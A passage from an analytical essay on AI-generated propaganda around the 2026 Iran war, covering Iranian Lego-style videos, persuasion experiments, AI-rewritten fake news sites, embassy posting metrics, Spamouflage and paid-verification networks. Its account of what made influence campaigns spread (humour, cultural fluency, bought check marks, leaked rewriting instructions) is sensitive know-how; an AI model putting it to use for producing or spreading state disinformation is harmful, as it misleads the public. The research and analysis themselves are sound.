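Emerson Brooking, who studies online conflict at the Atlantic Council, a Washington policy institute, thinks the two sides' videos differ in storytelling. He told Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that the White House clips have no story and are a series of explosions with an implied threat of more. The Lego videos run for several minutes, and viewers have to watch the whole thing to get the point. He also thinks people keep watching because the videos are so new, an advantage that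 will not last.

Humour is another possible explanation. Brooking's colleagues at the Atlantic Council's research lab credit it with drawing in people who take little interest in politics and would otherwise have skipped material about the war. Narges Bajoghli, an expert on Iranian media at Johns Hopkins University, says in a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima that the makers used arguments the American left and right were already having, and found that they could go viral if they were funny and clever enough.

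The makers' knowledge of American culture shows in the details. McNeil lists references to the bruise on Trump's hand, quarrels among his supporters and his defence secretary's confirmation hearing. 404 Media, an American technology news site, argues that Lego was a shrewd choice because almost anyone in the world recognizes it, whereas the White House's video game memes make sense only to people who know the games.

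The White House, however, was aiming mainly at Americans who already supported the war. Its clips may have worked as intended, and if so, their poor reception elsewhere is weak evidence of how well they were made.

Production quality does not seem to explain why one side did better, since both sides had enough of it. Some of Iran's successful posts also had almost no polish and needed no video model. The Iranian embassy in South Africa posted a picture of the Iranian flag with the words "Say hello to the new world superpower". An Iranian consulate mocked one of Trump's threats with a picture of a blank-faced dog waiting for Iranian civilisation to be destroyed, and NUS Middle East Institute cites that post as an example of one that went viral.

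My reading of this evidence would be too strong if it ruled polish out altogether.

Viewers tolerate rough animation only up to a point, and in June 2025 they had plenty of bad AI images of the first war to laugh at. The Lego videos probably needed good enough animation to find an audience, and story, jokes and local knowledge then decided how far they spread. These are expert judgments about a few hits. Testing them would require showing similar audiences the same script with better and worse animation.

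### What the tools supplied and what people supplied

Explosive Media has not said which models it uses, so how it divides work between people and AI is partly guesswork. Its rap vocals come from an AI voice, according to Recorded Future, and the animation is plainly synthetic. People chose Lego, which the group's spokesman called "a world language", picked the targets and decided when to publish.

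Analysts disagree about whether generative tools supply cultural fluency. Emma Briant, a scholar of propaganda, told the BBC that AI tools, trained largely on Western data, are ideal for making "culturally appropriate" material, which authoritarian governments had lacked when they addressed the West. If she is right, a state can get fluency from the same tools that produce its animation, and the case for equalization is much stronger. Alimardani instead credits Iranian institutions that have studied American audiences for decades. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Why Iranian Propaganda Is Getting Uncomfortably Good* likewise points to an older Iranian storytelling tradition and to the makers' knowledge of what platform algorithms reward.

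Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the work. A language model can supply idiomatic English, rhymes and well-known American references, but someone has to supply the details of this week's scandal, and the Iranian side was quick to use such events. After Trump posted a picture of himself as a Jesus-like healer, the Iranian embassy in Tajikistan published a video in which Jesus punches him into a fiery pit. The White House also had access to excellent models, but its posts did not have the same appeal abroad.

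Iranians also know American culture better than Americans know theirs. They grow up with American films, music and games, while few Americans know what is funny in Farsi. 404 Media points out that advertising rates on social media have for years given people in poorer countries a financial reason to learn what Americans click on. America's success in exporting its culture, which Nye counted as a source of soft power, thus made the country easier to mock in terms Americans understand. The stronger state has no equivalent way to learn the weaker one's culture, though generative tools can help with language. Early in the war, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, released a video in which AI made him appear to speak Farsi as he urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

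### AI text against human propaganda

In a 2024 study, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and four colleagues at Stanford tested the quality of AI propaganda (summarized in Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine*, 2024). They used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that is now long out of date. They started from real articles by covert Iranian and Russian propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points, including the claim that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had hit civilians.

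They then randomly assigned American participants to groups. About 25 percent of a control group that read only the claims agreed with them, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 43 percent of those who read GPT-3's version. When people edited the prompts and discarded articles that didn't make the intended point, agreement rose to nearly 53 percent.

Human-written propaganda raised agreement 22 percentage points above the control group. The early model's unaided propaganda raised it by 18 points, about four-fifths as much. With human help, the model's propaganda raised agreement by 28 points, more than the human-written propaganda did. People added those ten points by judging what to ask for and what to discard, and a government with good staff has more of that judgment.

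However, GPT-3 matched the writers of covert campaigns, which is a lower standard than matching a well-funded broadcaster. Goldstein also cautioned that many people had not made up their minds about the foreign policy questions tested, and that the model might move opinions less in a contest between two familiar candidates. Iran and Russia already employed people who could write such articles, so the model saved them labour, while a government without fluent writers of English gained an ability it had lacked.

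### Whether video persuades more than text

Generative tools have most recently made video cheap, so it matters whether video persuades people more than text does. Michael Tomz, one of Goldstein's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that deepfakes, realistic AI fakes of people or events, are "probably more persuasive than text" and more likely to go viral. This was his opinion, since their study tested only articles.

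Experiments on ordinary political video give his view limited support. *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 persuasive clips. For each message, participants were randomly assigned to watch the video, read a detailed transcript or see neither. People who watched were more likely to believe that the events shown had happened, but the effect on their attitudes was much smaller. The difference in attitudes between those who watched and those who read was about as large as the difference between those who read and those who saw neither, or smaller.

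In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found that fake videos of a politician in a scandal fooled many Americans, but no more than the same false story did as a headline or an audio recording.

These results suggest a smaller gain for the weak state, because any government with a fluent writer could already publish text for almost nothing, and video is only slightly more persuasive per viewer. But participants in experiments watch or read what researchers give them, whereas people on their phones choose. Many people who would watch a rapping Lego general for two minutes would never open an Iranian essay on the same subject. Video may therefore help mainly by getting a message seen at all, which the experiments were not designed to measure.

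### Open use in Taiwan and India

Nobody would mistake the Lego figures in the Iranian videos for real people, and the videos are not unusual in that respect. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who work against manipulation. In India they also interviewed political consultants, influencers and advertisers who make this kind of material.

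The interviewees working against manipulation had expected realistic fakes of candidates and events but saw relatively few. One Indian technology reporter said that campaigns had adopted the tools for voter outreach and political memes. Daepp and colleagues sorted the uses by whether the AI was obvious or hidden, and by whether the content promoted or attacked its subject. Indian creators often made the AI obvious, with labels or a cartoonish look, because hidden fakes carried legal and reputational risks. Much of their content praised candidates. In Taiwan, interviewees worried less about any single fake than about operations that made certain narratives look more widespread than they were.

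The gains people reported were mostly in efficiency. AI let them translate a message, convert it between text, sound and video, and vary its wording enough to evade detection. Daepp and colleagues also conclude that social context largely determines whether content resonates or spreads, in contrast to theories that attribute the scarcity of deepfakes to poor quality or high cost. Iran's experience fits that conclusion fairly well.

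Hidden use may be more common than it looked to the interviewees who hunt for fakes, because they cannot count the ones they miss. Nobody in the Taiwanese sample was making propaganda for China. The fieldwork ended in June 2024, before video models were good enough to make the clips that became famous in 2026. Creators now have much better tools for deception than the ones Daepp and colleagues asked about, though the legal and reputational risks that held Indian creators back remain. A foreign government has less reason to worry about these risks because a local court can hardly punish it.

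### What remains unequal

Cheap generative tools have largely removed rich states' lead in short, topical animation, but not in long documentaries, live news or authentic footage from inside a military operation.

Talent is also unequal, but a state cannot always use the talent in its own country. The United States has more skilled animators, comedy writers and film-makers than Iran, but in March 2026 several of them asked the White House to stop using their work. The US government had also lost staff of its own when the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation in April 2025. According to Small Wars Journal, the closure almost certainly hurt Washington's ability to respond in a coordinated way. A later administration could rebuild such an office and hire people who understand foreign audiences better. Iran has a smaller pool of talent, and has shrunk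 it further by cutting most of its citizens off from the internet.

The leading video models come from American and Chinese companies, so a weak state that relies on them has to accept whatever version those companies sell. American firms such as OpenAI do not offer their services in Iran. Users there can get around this with foreign accounts, at some risk of losing access during a war. Khamenei ordered a national AI strategy in 2021, but sanctions and isolation have severely limited it, according to Recorded Future.

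Downloadable models weaken that dependence. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba published some of its Wan video models for anyone to run on their own computers, and no company or government can take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. Downloaded copies become outdated as newer models appear, but an older model may be good enough for a two-minute cartoon about this week's news.

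## How much scale adds

Explosive Media became famous with fewer than twenty Lego-style videos. Other propagandists use similar tools to produce thousands of items a month, and many warnings about AI propaganda concern that quantity. Scale, the number of items a state or its supporters can produce and post, used to depend on how many people they could pay. At the height of its work on the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week, or two or three per person, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

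A handful of people can now match that output, but what a state gains by doing so is less clear. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

### DCWeekly before and after AI

The best measurement of how much AI adds to output comes from DCWeekly.org, a fake American news site with invented journalists. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Researchers had already copied almost everything on the site, and *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 22,889 articles it posted between April and November 2023. This study is unrelated to the similarly titled one based on interviews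 in Taiwan and India.

The site began using AI on 20 September 2023. Until then its operators copied stories word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and sometimes replaced the original outlet's name with their own. Afterwards they had OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is fairly certain because one article from that day included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. The operators also had the model rate stories for importance, presumably to help them choose which to run.

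After the site switched to AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before that to avoid overstating AI's effect. They cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

Copying and pasting already took almost no effort, so AI probably raised output by easing a shortage of suitable stories. A site that only copies can use only articles that already have the slant it wants. Once a model could add the slant, the operators could also use mainstream news and translated Russian reports, and the variety of topics rose by about 55 percent on the measure Wack and colleagues used.

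They then tested whether the AI articles were worse. They picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and had 880 American adults read from one set or the other. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The copied articles did slightly better than the AI versions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and both groups found the site equally credible.

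Each AI article therefore persuaded about as well as a copied one, and the site published 2.4 times as many. Total persuasion would have risen 2.4-fold only if average readership per article had held steady, and the study has no readership figures. Most of the articles may not have been meant to persuade anyone. Wack and colleagues think they served to make the site look like a working newsroom while it passed off more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One of those stories, which claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress.

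A site posing as a local news outlet needs only enough articles to look real. A visitor who wonders whether it is real looks at a page or two, so thousands more articles don't make it more convincing. But cheap production did help the operators recover. After the BBC's report, several similar sites appeared, posing as local outlets in other American cities.

### Leaked instructions in a French campaign

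The operators of a later French-language campaign left much of their production method visible. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, studied 2,646 articles from 84 sites that posed as news outlets. The sites belonged to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that French government investigators had exposed.

On 50 of the 84 sites, at least one article contained part of the model's instructions or some other trace of the process that nobody had removed before publication. One article included a checklist of ten instructions, with the model's notes on how it had met each one. The model had rewritten the source article in French, removed every mention of other news outlets, added condemnations of President Macron and the Ukrainian leadership, and described Putin favourably. Another instruction concerned France's economic problems, which the source article never mentioned,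 so the model added a criticism of global economic systems instead.

The rest of the collection fits those instructions. About 10 percent of the campaign's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent of articles from the mainstream French press. About 11 percent of the campaign's sentences contained quotations, compared with 32 percent of the mainstream ones. The two collections differ in purpose as well as authorship, so AI may not explain all of the difference. Icard and colleagues also used another AI model to find the leaked instructions and did not check its results against human readers' judgments.

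To identify the model behind the articles, researchers used language models' known tendency to make fewer changes when asked to rewrite AI-written text. The results fit Meta's Llama 3, which anyone can download, though models from the French company Mistral fit at least as well. An operator who runs a downloaded model pays for little more than hardware and electricity.

The study is good evidence that one operation could keep dozens of outlets supplied while doing very little checking. It has no audience figures, and all the sites have since shut down.

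### The Iranian embassies' posts

Iran's embassies also published far more than before, and they did find an audience, so their accounts are the best place to separate the effect of volume from other factors. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, Sikora and Bodnar (2026) counted posts from about 150 X accounts of Iranian diplomats and officials in *Iran’s diplomats launch a meme war*. They compared the 50 days before the war with its first 50 days, up to 18 April 2026. The per-post rows below are calculated from their totals.

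| | 50 days before | First 50 days of war | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,500 | 40,000 | 3.8 times |
| Views | 55 million | 896 million | 16.3 times |
| Views per post | 5,200 | 22,400 | 4.3 times |
| Likes per post | 63 | 550 | 8.8 times |
| Comments per post | 18 | 22 | 1.2 times |
| Posts with a million views or more | 2 | 200 | 100 times |

The table leaves out shares because Sikora and Bodnar count 76 million of them and 22 million likes, an unusual ratio for X. The share total may be inflated because each repost carries the share count of the original post.

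Views rose about sixteenfold (Sikora and Bodnar write 14-fold, but their totals give 16.3). The number of posts rose 3.8-fold and views per post rose 4.3-fold, so on a log scale the increase in posts nominally accounts for about half of the growth.

This split probably overstates the effect of volume, because it assumes that the extra posts drew as many views as the average post. The 200 posts that reached a million views made up half a percent of the wartime posts and at least 22 percent of the views. Before the war, roughly one post in 5,000 reached a million views. At that rate, the accounts would have had about eight such posts during the war, and they would have needed more than a million posts in 50 days to get 200.

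*Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X*, by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom for Iranians, gives another reason to discount the volume of posts. It covers 42,600 posts by 98 embassies and consulates from 28 February to 10 May, which drew 597 million views. Reposts made up 44 percent of the posts and original posts only 29 percent. Reposting takes one tap, so much of the increase needed neither AI nor much work.

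The embassies that posted most were also not always the most liked. ISD counted six accounts that each got more likes in the war's first 50 days than all 150 accounts combined had got before it. The missions in Japan, Australia and Hungary were among the five that posted most, but they are not among those six. The embassies in Zimbabwe and India are, though neither was among the five that posted most.

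### War interest and the mocking style

The 4.3-fold rise in views per post reflects both public interest in the war and the accounts' new style of jokes and insults, known online as shitposting. Sikora and Bodnar argue that the war alone cannot explain the rise, because conflicts usually bring diplomats only moderately more attention. But they have no comparison group. Figures for the same accounts during the Twelve-Day War of June 2025, or for other governments' embassies in 2026, would have helped show how many views a war adds by itself.

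The timing suggests that interest in the war drove engagement. ASL19 found that engagement peaked in early April, during military escalation and threats against Iranian infrastructure. Two of the six leading accounts ISD identified belonged to the foreign minister and the speaker of parliament, whose wartime statements were news whatever their tone.

The growth in Iranian embassies' followings suggests that style attracts an audience. People can follow the war without Iran's embassy in South Africa, yet its following grew from about 4,000 to more than 150,000 in 50 days. The embassy in Zimbabwe gained over 71,000 followers in a week after two jokes. It replied "We've lost the keys" when Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, and when he set a deadline of 8 p.m., it asked him to move it to the small hours of the morning.

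The ratio of likes to comments supports the same conclusion. On X, many comments and few likes often mean that readers dislike a post. These accounts got about 3.5 likes per comment before the war and 25 during it. Sympathy for a country under attack could explain some of that change, but so could the posts' humor.

The data don't show how much of the increase in views came from the war and how much from style and other factors. If the war alone doubled the average post's views, everything else accounts for a further factor of 2.1. If it tripled them, the remaining factor is 1.4. A reasonable guess is that the war raised views on all the posts and the jokes produced most of the hits. But the jokes were often replies to Trump's threats, so the escalation gave them material as well as an audience.

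Some of the most viewed posts used AI. The top one, an AI video of Jesus punishing Trump, got 24.1 million views. The embassy in South Africa got 8.8 million with an AI song about the American blockade, taken from a German content creator. The four-word remark about the keys got 6.9 million.

### Cyabra's 47 accounts

The results for covert accounts are similar. Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, investigated two waves of pro-Iranian material. Its *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) reports that in the first week of the war, tens of thousands of fake accounts spread more than 37,000 AI-generated or manipulated items, which gained over 145 million views, or about 3,900 per item.

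The second wave was much smaller. Cyabra's *How Iran Uses AI-Generated Content* (2026) covers 47 fake accounts on TikTok and Facebook that gained over 40 million views with invented scenes of American grief, such as rows of flag-draped coffins and children mourning their fathers. The accounts posted hundreds of videos that seem to come from only two or three prompts. Even if they posted a thousand videos, the average was 40,000 views per video, ten times the average for the first wave.

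One of the 47 accounts gained 17 million of those views, according to Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*. That account had built a following before the war with harmless videos featuring children. The other 46 averaged about half a million views each.

These figures need some caution. The last of those reports also gives the first wave a reach of 18 million "potential views", which is hard to reconcile with 145 million. The link to Iran is based on the accounts' resemblance to earlier Iran-linked operations, but fake videos of weeping soldiers also make money. PolitiFact found 11 accounts that mostly posted AI videos of American service members. These videos had 29.6 million views, and PolitiFact noted that platforms pay creators for viral posts. An account that switches from videos of funny children to videos of grieving ones could belong to an intelligence service that built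 an audience first or to someone trying to make money from views.

Mass-produced media can draw a large audience when views are the only aim. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, describes more than two dozen channels that published synthetic news with AI presenters and had nearly two million subscribers. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that nobody watches mass-produced material. But the channels' operators could publish whatever drew viewers, while a government has a message to get across.

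### Notes about AI on X

Counting posts from known accounts misses fakes posted by anyone else. Brookings, a Washington research institute, tried to estimate the total from Community Notes, which X's users write to correct or add context to other people's posts. More than 5,000 notes written since the start of the war mentioned AI, a record. Notes mentioning AI made up about 1.5 percent of all notes around the 2024 American election and 7 to 8 percent in the two months before the analysis.

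A note is a volunteer's opinion about a post and can be wrong. Some users call genuine footage fake because they dislike what is in it. The search terms were also broad enough, with "bot", "chatbot" and the names of several AI products, to count notes that accused an account of being automated or complained that a chatbot had misjudged a real video. X's chatbot, Grok, labelled videos of Netanyahu as deepfakes during the war. Several notes can concern the same post, and most never appear publicly because too few raters with differing views agree that they help.

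The count can also be too low, since a convincing fake may attract no note. The increase began before the war, with surges after the Bondi Beach attack in Australia and violence involving immigration officers in Minnesota. Even at the peak, fewer than one note in ten mentioned AI. The increase is fair evidence that suspicion of AI has become much more common on X, but weak evidence of how much AI material Iran or anyone else posted.

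Recorded Future gives volume more weight. It judges that Iran's ability to flood the internet mattered more than any single fake, because the flood outpaced moderators, researchers and rebuttals. Brookings' data offer some support for the claim about moderation, since the proportion of notes that raters found helpful has fallen over time. If volunteers can check only so many posts a day, extra fakes can help a propagandist even when few people see each one, because checking them leaves some others unchecked.

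### Spamouflage

China has far more resources than Iran, but its best-known covert network, which researchers call Spamouflage, has achieved very little for its effort. This China-linked collection of fake accounts has been active on several platforms for years, attacking Beijing's critics and, more recently, commenting on other countries' politics.

One Spamouflage campaign is close to a before-and-after test of AI images. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) found 90 Facebook profiles and 13 Instagram profiles attacking the Tibetan exile leadership before a vote in April. Some of these profiles had attacked the same leader, Penpa Tsering, in July 2022 with visibly cruder pictures. Despite the better pictures in 2026, virtually none of the posts drew a response from real users. The network's own accounts shared one post more than 300 times,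 and nobody else seems to have reacted to it.

The network did no better when it targeted a much larger audience. *The #Americans - Season 2*, published by the network analysis company Graphika days before the November midterm elections, describes three sets of accounts, many posing as American voters, that posted divisive material about American politics. Most of the engagement with each set came from other accounts in the same set. The main exception was an account with 13,700 followers, which regularly got some reactions from real people.

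OpenAI found the same pattern in two other operations of probable Chinese origin that used ChatGPT to write comments in bulk. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) puts both in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI is not neutral here, since some of the accounts spread false claims about the company, but outside researchers have reached similar findings.

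X said in August that it had found about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts (Moon 2026, *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*). *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the American defence contractor Two Six Technologies, tracked pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The typical account got one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. But about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year, with tens of thousands of followers each, averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post. Each of their posts therefore got, on average, at least as many reactions as 50 posts from a typical account.

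Over the same period, as AI made posts cheaper, the fake accounts posted half as much, but they used more pictures, and the Russian ones used more languages. Two Six Technologies left out short-lived accounts that push a single story, so it may have missed some of the newest campaigns. American officials have since described hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, opening and running fake accounts for Iran, China and groups in Israel. However, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) reports that the campaigns were crude.

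### Where extra volume stops helping

Posting more multiplies the audience that each item would find on its own. For Spamouflage that audience is close to zero, so ten times as many posts would still reach almost nobody. For the Iranian embassies in wartime, one post in 200 reached a million views, so another 200 posts should have produced about one more hit, if they were as good as the first ones and readers had not tired of the joke. Embassy staff can repost as often as they like, but they can't write a good reply to a threat from Trump until he makes it.

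Repetition is the best argument for scaling past that point. People tend to judge a claim truer when they have seen or heard it before (the illusory truth effect), and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that AI could strengthen this effect by rewording one message for many accounts. But the same people have to see the message several times, and accounts that nobody follows can't reach them repeatedly.

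Extra output helps an organization most when it already has an audience. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes four people who used the company's model, Claude, to write for Russian state media outlets including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. With Claude, each person produced far more than one writer could alone. The published results ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to captions and scripts for live television. AI-assisted writing of this kind favours governments that own broadcasters, and the biggest broadcasters they own belong to large states.

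A weak state benefits from scale mainly at the low end. It needs enough material to answer the day's events in several languages, and a small staff can now produce that with generative tools. A richer opponent can publish twenty times as much, but on the evidence from the Spamouflage network, the surplus may reach hardly anyone. It is unclear whether that network failed because its audience was saturated or because its posts were dull, and better writers would help only in the second case. Ahead of the midterms, its operators apparently tried another solution, taking over an established Philippine culture account with more than 200,000 followers.

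## What audiences reward in wartime

The Spamouflage network's posts failed because hardly anyone wanted to see them. But for days after a large wartime strike, millions of people who rarely follow foreign news look for pictures of it and watch whatever they find. Governments supply some of those pictures, but many come from hobbyists, opportunists and sympathizers acting on their own. If this demand favours one side, that side gains an advantage that doesn't appear in any government's budget.

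### How an explosion becomes a fake video

When an event happens, people want to see it, but at first there is little verified footage. Social media feeds promote whichever available posts hold attention best. The people behind those posts gain followers or money, and they and their imitators then make more like them.

Audiences can want pictures of an attack before there is confirmation that it happened. In June 2025, before anyone had confirmed a launch, someone posted an image on X announcing that Iran had launched missiles at Israel. The post later drew 4.5 million views, according to *Old and AI-generated content circulates amid Middle East conflict* by EBU Spotlight, the verification service of Europe's public broadcasters.

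Both governments made real footage scarcer. Israel asked people not to share pictures of areas hit by missiles, which may have helped fakes circulate, according to *Israel-Iran War* (2025), a monthly brief from EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers. Iran had imposed a near-total internet blackout on much of the country by 18 June, according to Alimardani and Gregory's *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (2025).

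The first day of the June war offers a rough test of whether scarcity matters. EDMO's *The First AI War* is an analysis by Factnameh, a group of Iranian fact-checkers based in Canada. When Israel struck Tehran on 13 June, Factnameh expected the usual flood of old photographs with false captions but found none, because residents had filled social media with genuine footage. AI fakes arrived within a day, after Iran had fired back, and many showed destruction in Israel. That fits the scarcity explanation, but the evidence covers only one day in one city. Real footage also could not have satisfied the people who wanted to see Tel Aviv in ruins, because the city was still standing.

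The design of a social media feed affects how users divide their attention. *Elite Proxies, Algorithmic Bottlenecks, and Multi-Platform Information Cascades* (Mehmetcik, 2026) compared reactions to President Trump's war statements on two sites: X, where an algorithm ranks posts, and Bluesky, where users choose their own feeds. On X, a single chain of reposts made up 55.8 percent of the 1,386 posts collected. The 8,505 posts from Bluesky were much more varied. Mehmetcik attributes the contrast to both the software and the different people each site attracts.

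A creator can profit from a war even if their posts earn nothing at first, because followers give an account resale value. People buy and sell accounts that are eligible for payments. PolitiFact (2025) found that an X account opened during the June war in the name of Sahar Emami, a presenter on Iranian state television, published about 2,000 posts in two weeks, many of them AI-generated or out of context. It had more than 190,000 followers by 1 July.

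### Shock, spectacle and ridicule

Sensational content draws attention through shock, spectacle, ridicule or novelty. Shock evokes fear, grief or disgust, as in the AI videos of captured American soldiers kneeling beside Iranian flags. Spectacle relies on scale, such as a skyline on fire. Ridicule makes a powerful person look foolish, as the Lego-style videos do. Novelty can strengthen any of these, but it wears off.

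Wartime content varies in how much it depends on being believed. A video of captured soldiers loses most of its force once viewers learn the capture never happened. A fake scene of a burning city may still be worth watching as fantasy, and at least one TikTok account regularly makes such scenes. A joke, such as Jesus throwing Trump into a fiery pit, doesn't need to be believed. Fact-checking should therefore weaken shocking content the most and ridicule very little, so a government that relies on jokes has less to fear from exposure.

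### The fabrications of June 2025

EDMO's 31 participating organizations published 1,502 fact-checks in June, the month of the war, and 212 of them concerned the war. AI-generated material featured in 147 of the 1,502, or 10 percent, the highest share the network had recorded. These figures cover only what fact-checkers chose to examine, which was probably weighted towards posts that were already popular.

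The most quoted statistic about that war is that three fake videos drew over 100 million views. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, an opinion piece on a security news site, gives it right after a sentence about EDMO, so a reader would naturally credit EDMO, but neither the monthly brief nor Factnameh's analysis contains it. BGR's *Israel-Iran Conflict Sees Massive Surge In Fake, AI-Generated Content*, a technology site's report, traces it to BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, which added up the views of three AI videos across several platforms.

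The total counts some people several times and includes viewers who watched to laugh or to check whether a clip was real. It still implies that the fakes, which required no bombers or film library to make, averaged more than 33 million views each. The White House's most prominent strike video got about twice that on X in 2026.

Hobbyists made some of the best-known fakes, and Iranian state media chose from these existing images. The Tehran Times, a state-affiliated English-language paper, posted an aerial video of a flattened city on X with the words "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh traced the video to an Arabic-language TikTok account that regularly makes videos of imaginary destruction. A picture of a huge crater, which people shared as proof of an Iranian strike on Israel, came from an art account that had posted it before the war.

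Other fakes came from people with no visible stake in the war. On 15 June a user in the Philippines posted a video of wrecked buildings on a Facebook page that posed as a news source, and said it was live from Haifa. The post drew more than 700,000 views, and the page was eligible for Stars, a Meta programme through which viewers send creators money. Six users reported the post, but Meta did not review it. Meta disabled three linked accounts and removed the page only after the Oversight Board, which rules on the company's moderation decisions, took up the case (*Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*) and asked who was behind the page.

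Most of the false stories exaggerated Iran's counter-attack, according to EDMO, but fakes served Israel too. On 23 June, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many dissidents. Israel's foreign minister posted a clip of a precise blast opening its gates. Alimardani and Gregory report that forensic analysis found the clip was probably AI-made, partly because it contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article. It was on social media within an hour, and the BBC and Sky News soon shared it. The clip showed an audience hostile to the Iranian government the liberation it had hoped to see, but the real bombing killed prisoners, visitors and nearby residents.

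### Whether false or emotional material spreads further

These cases are hits that journalists noticed, so they cannot show that falsehood or emotion generally helps a post spread. The best-known evidence that falsehood does is a 2018 study in Science by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, who traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter. They found that users were 70 percent more likely to retweet false stories than true ones, and they suggested that novelty was part of the reason. But they included only stories that fact-checking organizations had ruled on. Most true news is never fact-checked, so their true stories may be unrepresentative. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021 and found that, although false stories reached more people, false and true stories spread in nearly the same pattern in cascades of the same size.

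The evidence on emotion is shakier. In 2017 William Brady and colleagues reported that each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn tested this on other sets of tweets in 2021 and got inconsistent results. They also showed that a deliberately silly measure, the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet, could predict sharing about as well. Links between wording and sharing are easy to find in millions of tweets but hard to interpret.

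In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) studied 82,076 misleading posts on X that carried a helpful Community Note between January 2023 and January 2025. About 7 percent contained AI-generated material. After allowing for topic, tone, media type and account size, these posts drew 16 percent more reposts, 19 percent more likes and 12 percent more impressions than the other misleading posts.

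An AI model that the researchers had checked against human coders also rated the AI posts as less convincing, with 77 percent low in believability compared with 62 percent of the other misleading posts. Nearly 19 percent of the AI posts were about entertainment, about twice the share among the others, and fewer had a negative tone. People apparently like and share a good deal of AI material that would not, or at least should not, fool them. Negative posts drew 27 percent more reposts but 10 percent fewer impressions.

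Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, found something similar in more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts running to January 2026. They called a post viral if it was in the top 1 percent for interactions that month. AI images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all misleading image posts. The ratio for AI videos was 1.25. Relative to their likes, AI posts drew fewer replies and reposts than real footage with a false caption, which tends to start arguments.

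Both studies leave out accurate posts and miss any fake that no volunteer noticed. Both find a modest advantage for AI material, but an extra 12 percent of impressions cannot explain a video with 30 million views.

### BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War

ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) provides the most detailed example of wartime demand. It describes two networks of pro-Iranian accounts, which ISD's analysts named BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War. The analysts found them partly because X kept recommending their posts in the analysts' own "For You" feeds. Between 28 February and 27 March, the two networks' posts drew more than 1.1 billion views.

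| | BRICS4CLICKS | Verified4War |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts studied | 23 | 18 |
| Views | 772 million | 370 million |
| Likes | 14 million | 1.5 million |
| Views per like | 55 | 247 |
| Reposts that shared the network's own posts | 82% | 91% |
| Apparent location of accounts | West Asia | Mostly South and Southeast Asia |

The locations could be wrong if the operators used VPNs. Most of the BRICS4CLICKS accounts had names that suggested news outlets in Iran, Russia, China, India or North Korea. The Verified4War accounts tended to use parody and military names, such as "USA ARMY NEWS", perhaps to avoid X's ban on impersonation. All 18 changed their usernames in March.

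Most of the accounts also had a blue check mark, which X used to give to notable people after checking their identity and now sells with its Premium subscription. Nearly two-thirds of the BRICS4CLICKS accounts had bought one since February, and 82 percent of the Verified4War accounts had bought one in February or March. A subscription costs a few dollars a month and makes an account's posts more visible, and the mark can still look like a sign of trustworthiness to users scrolling past. For that price, the operators got a little of the distribution and respectable appearance that state broadcasters spent decades acquiring.

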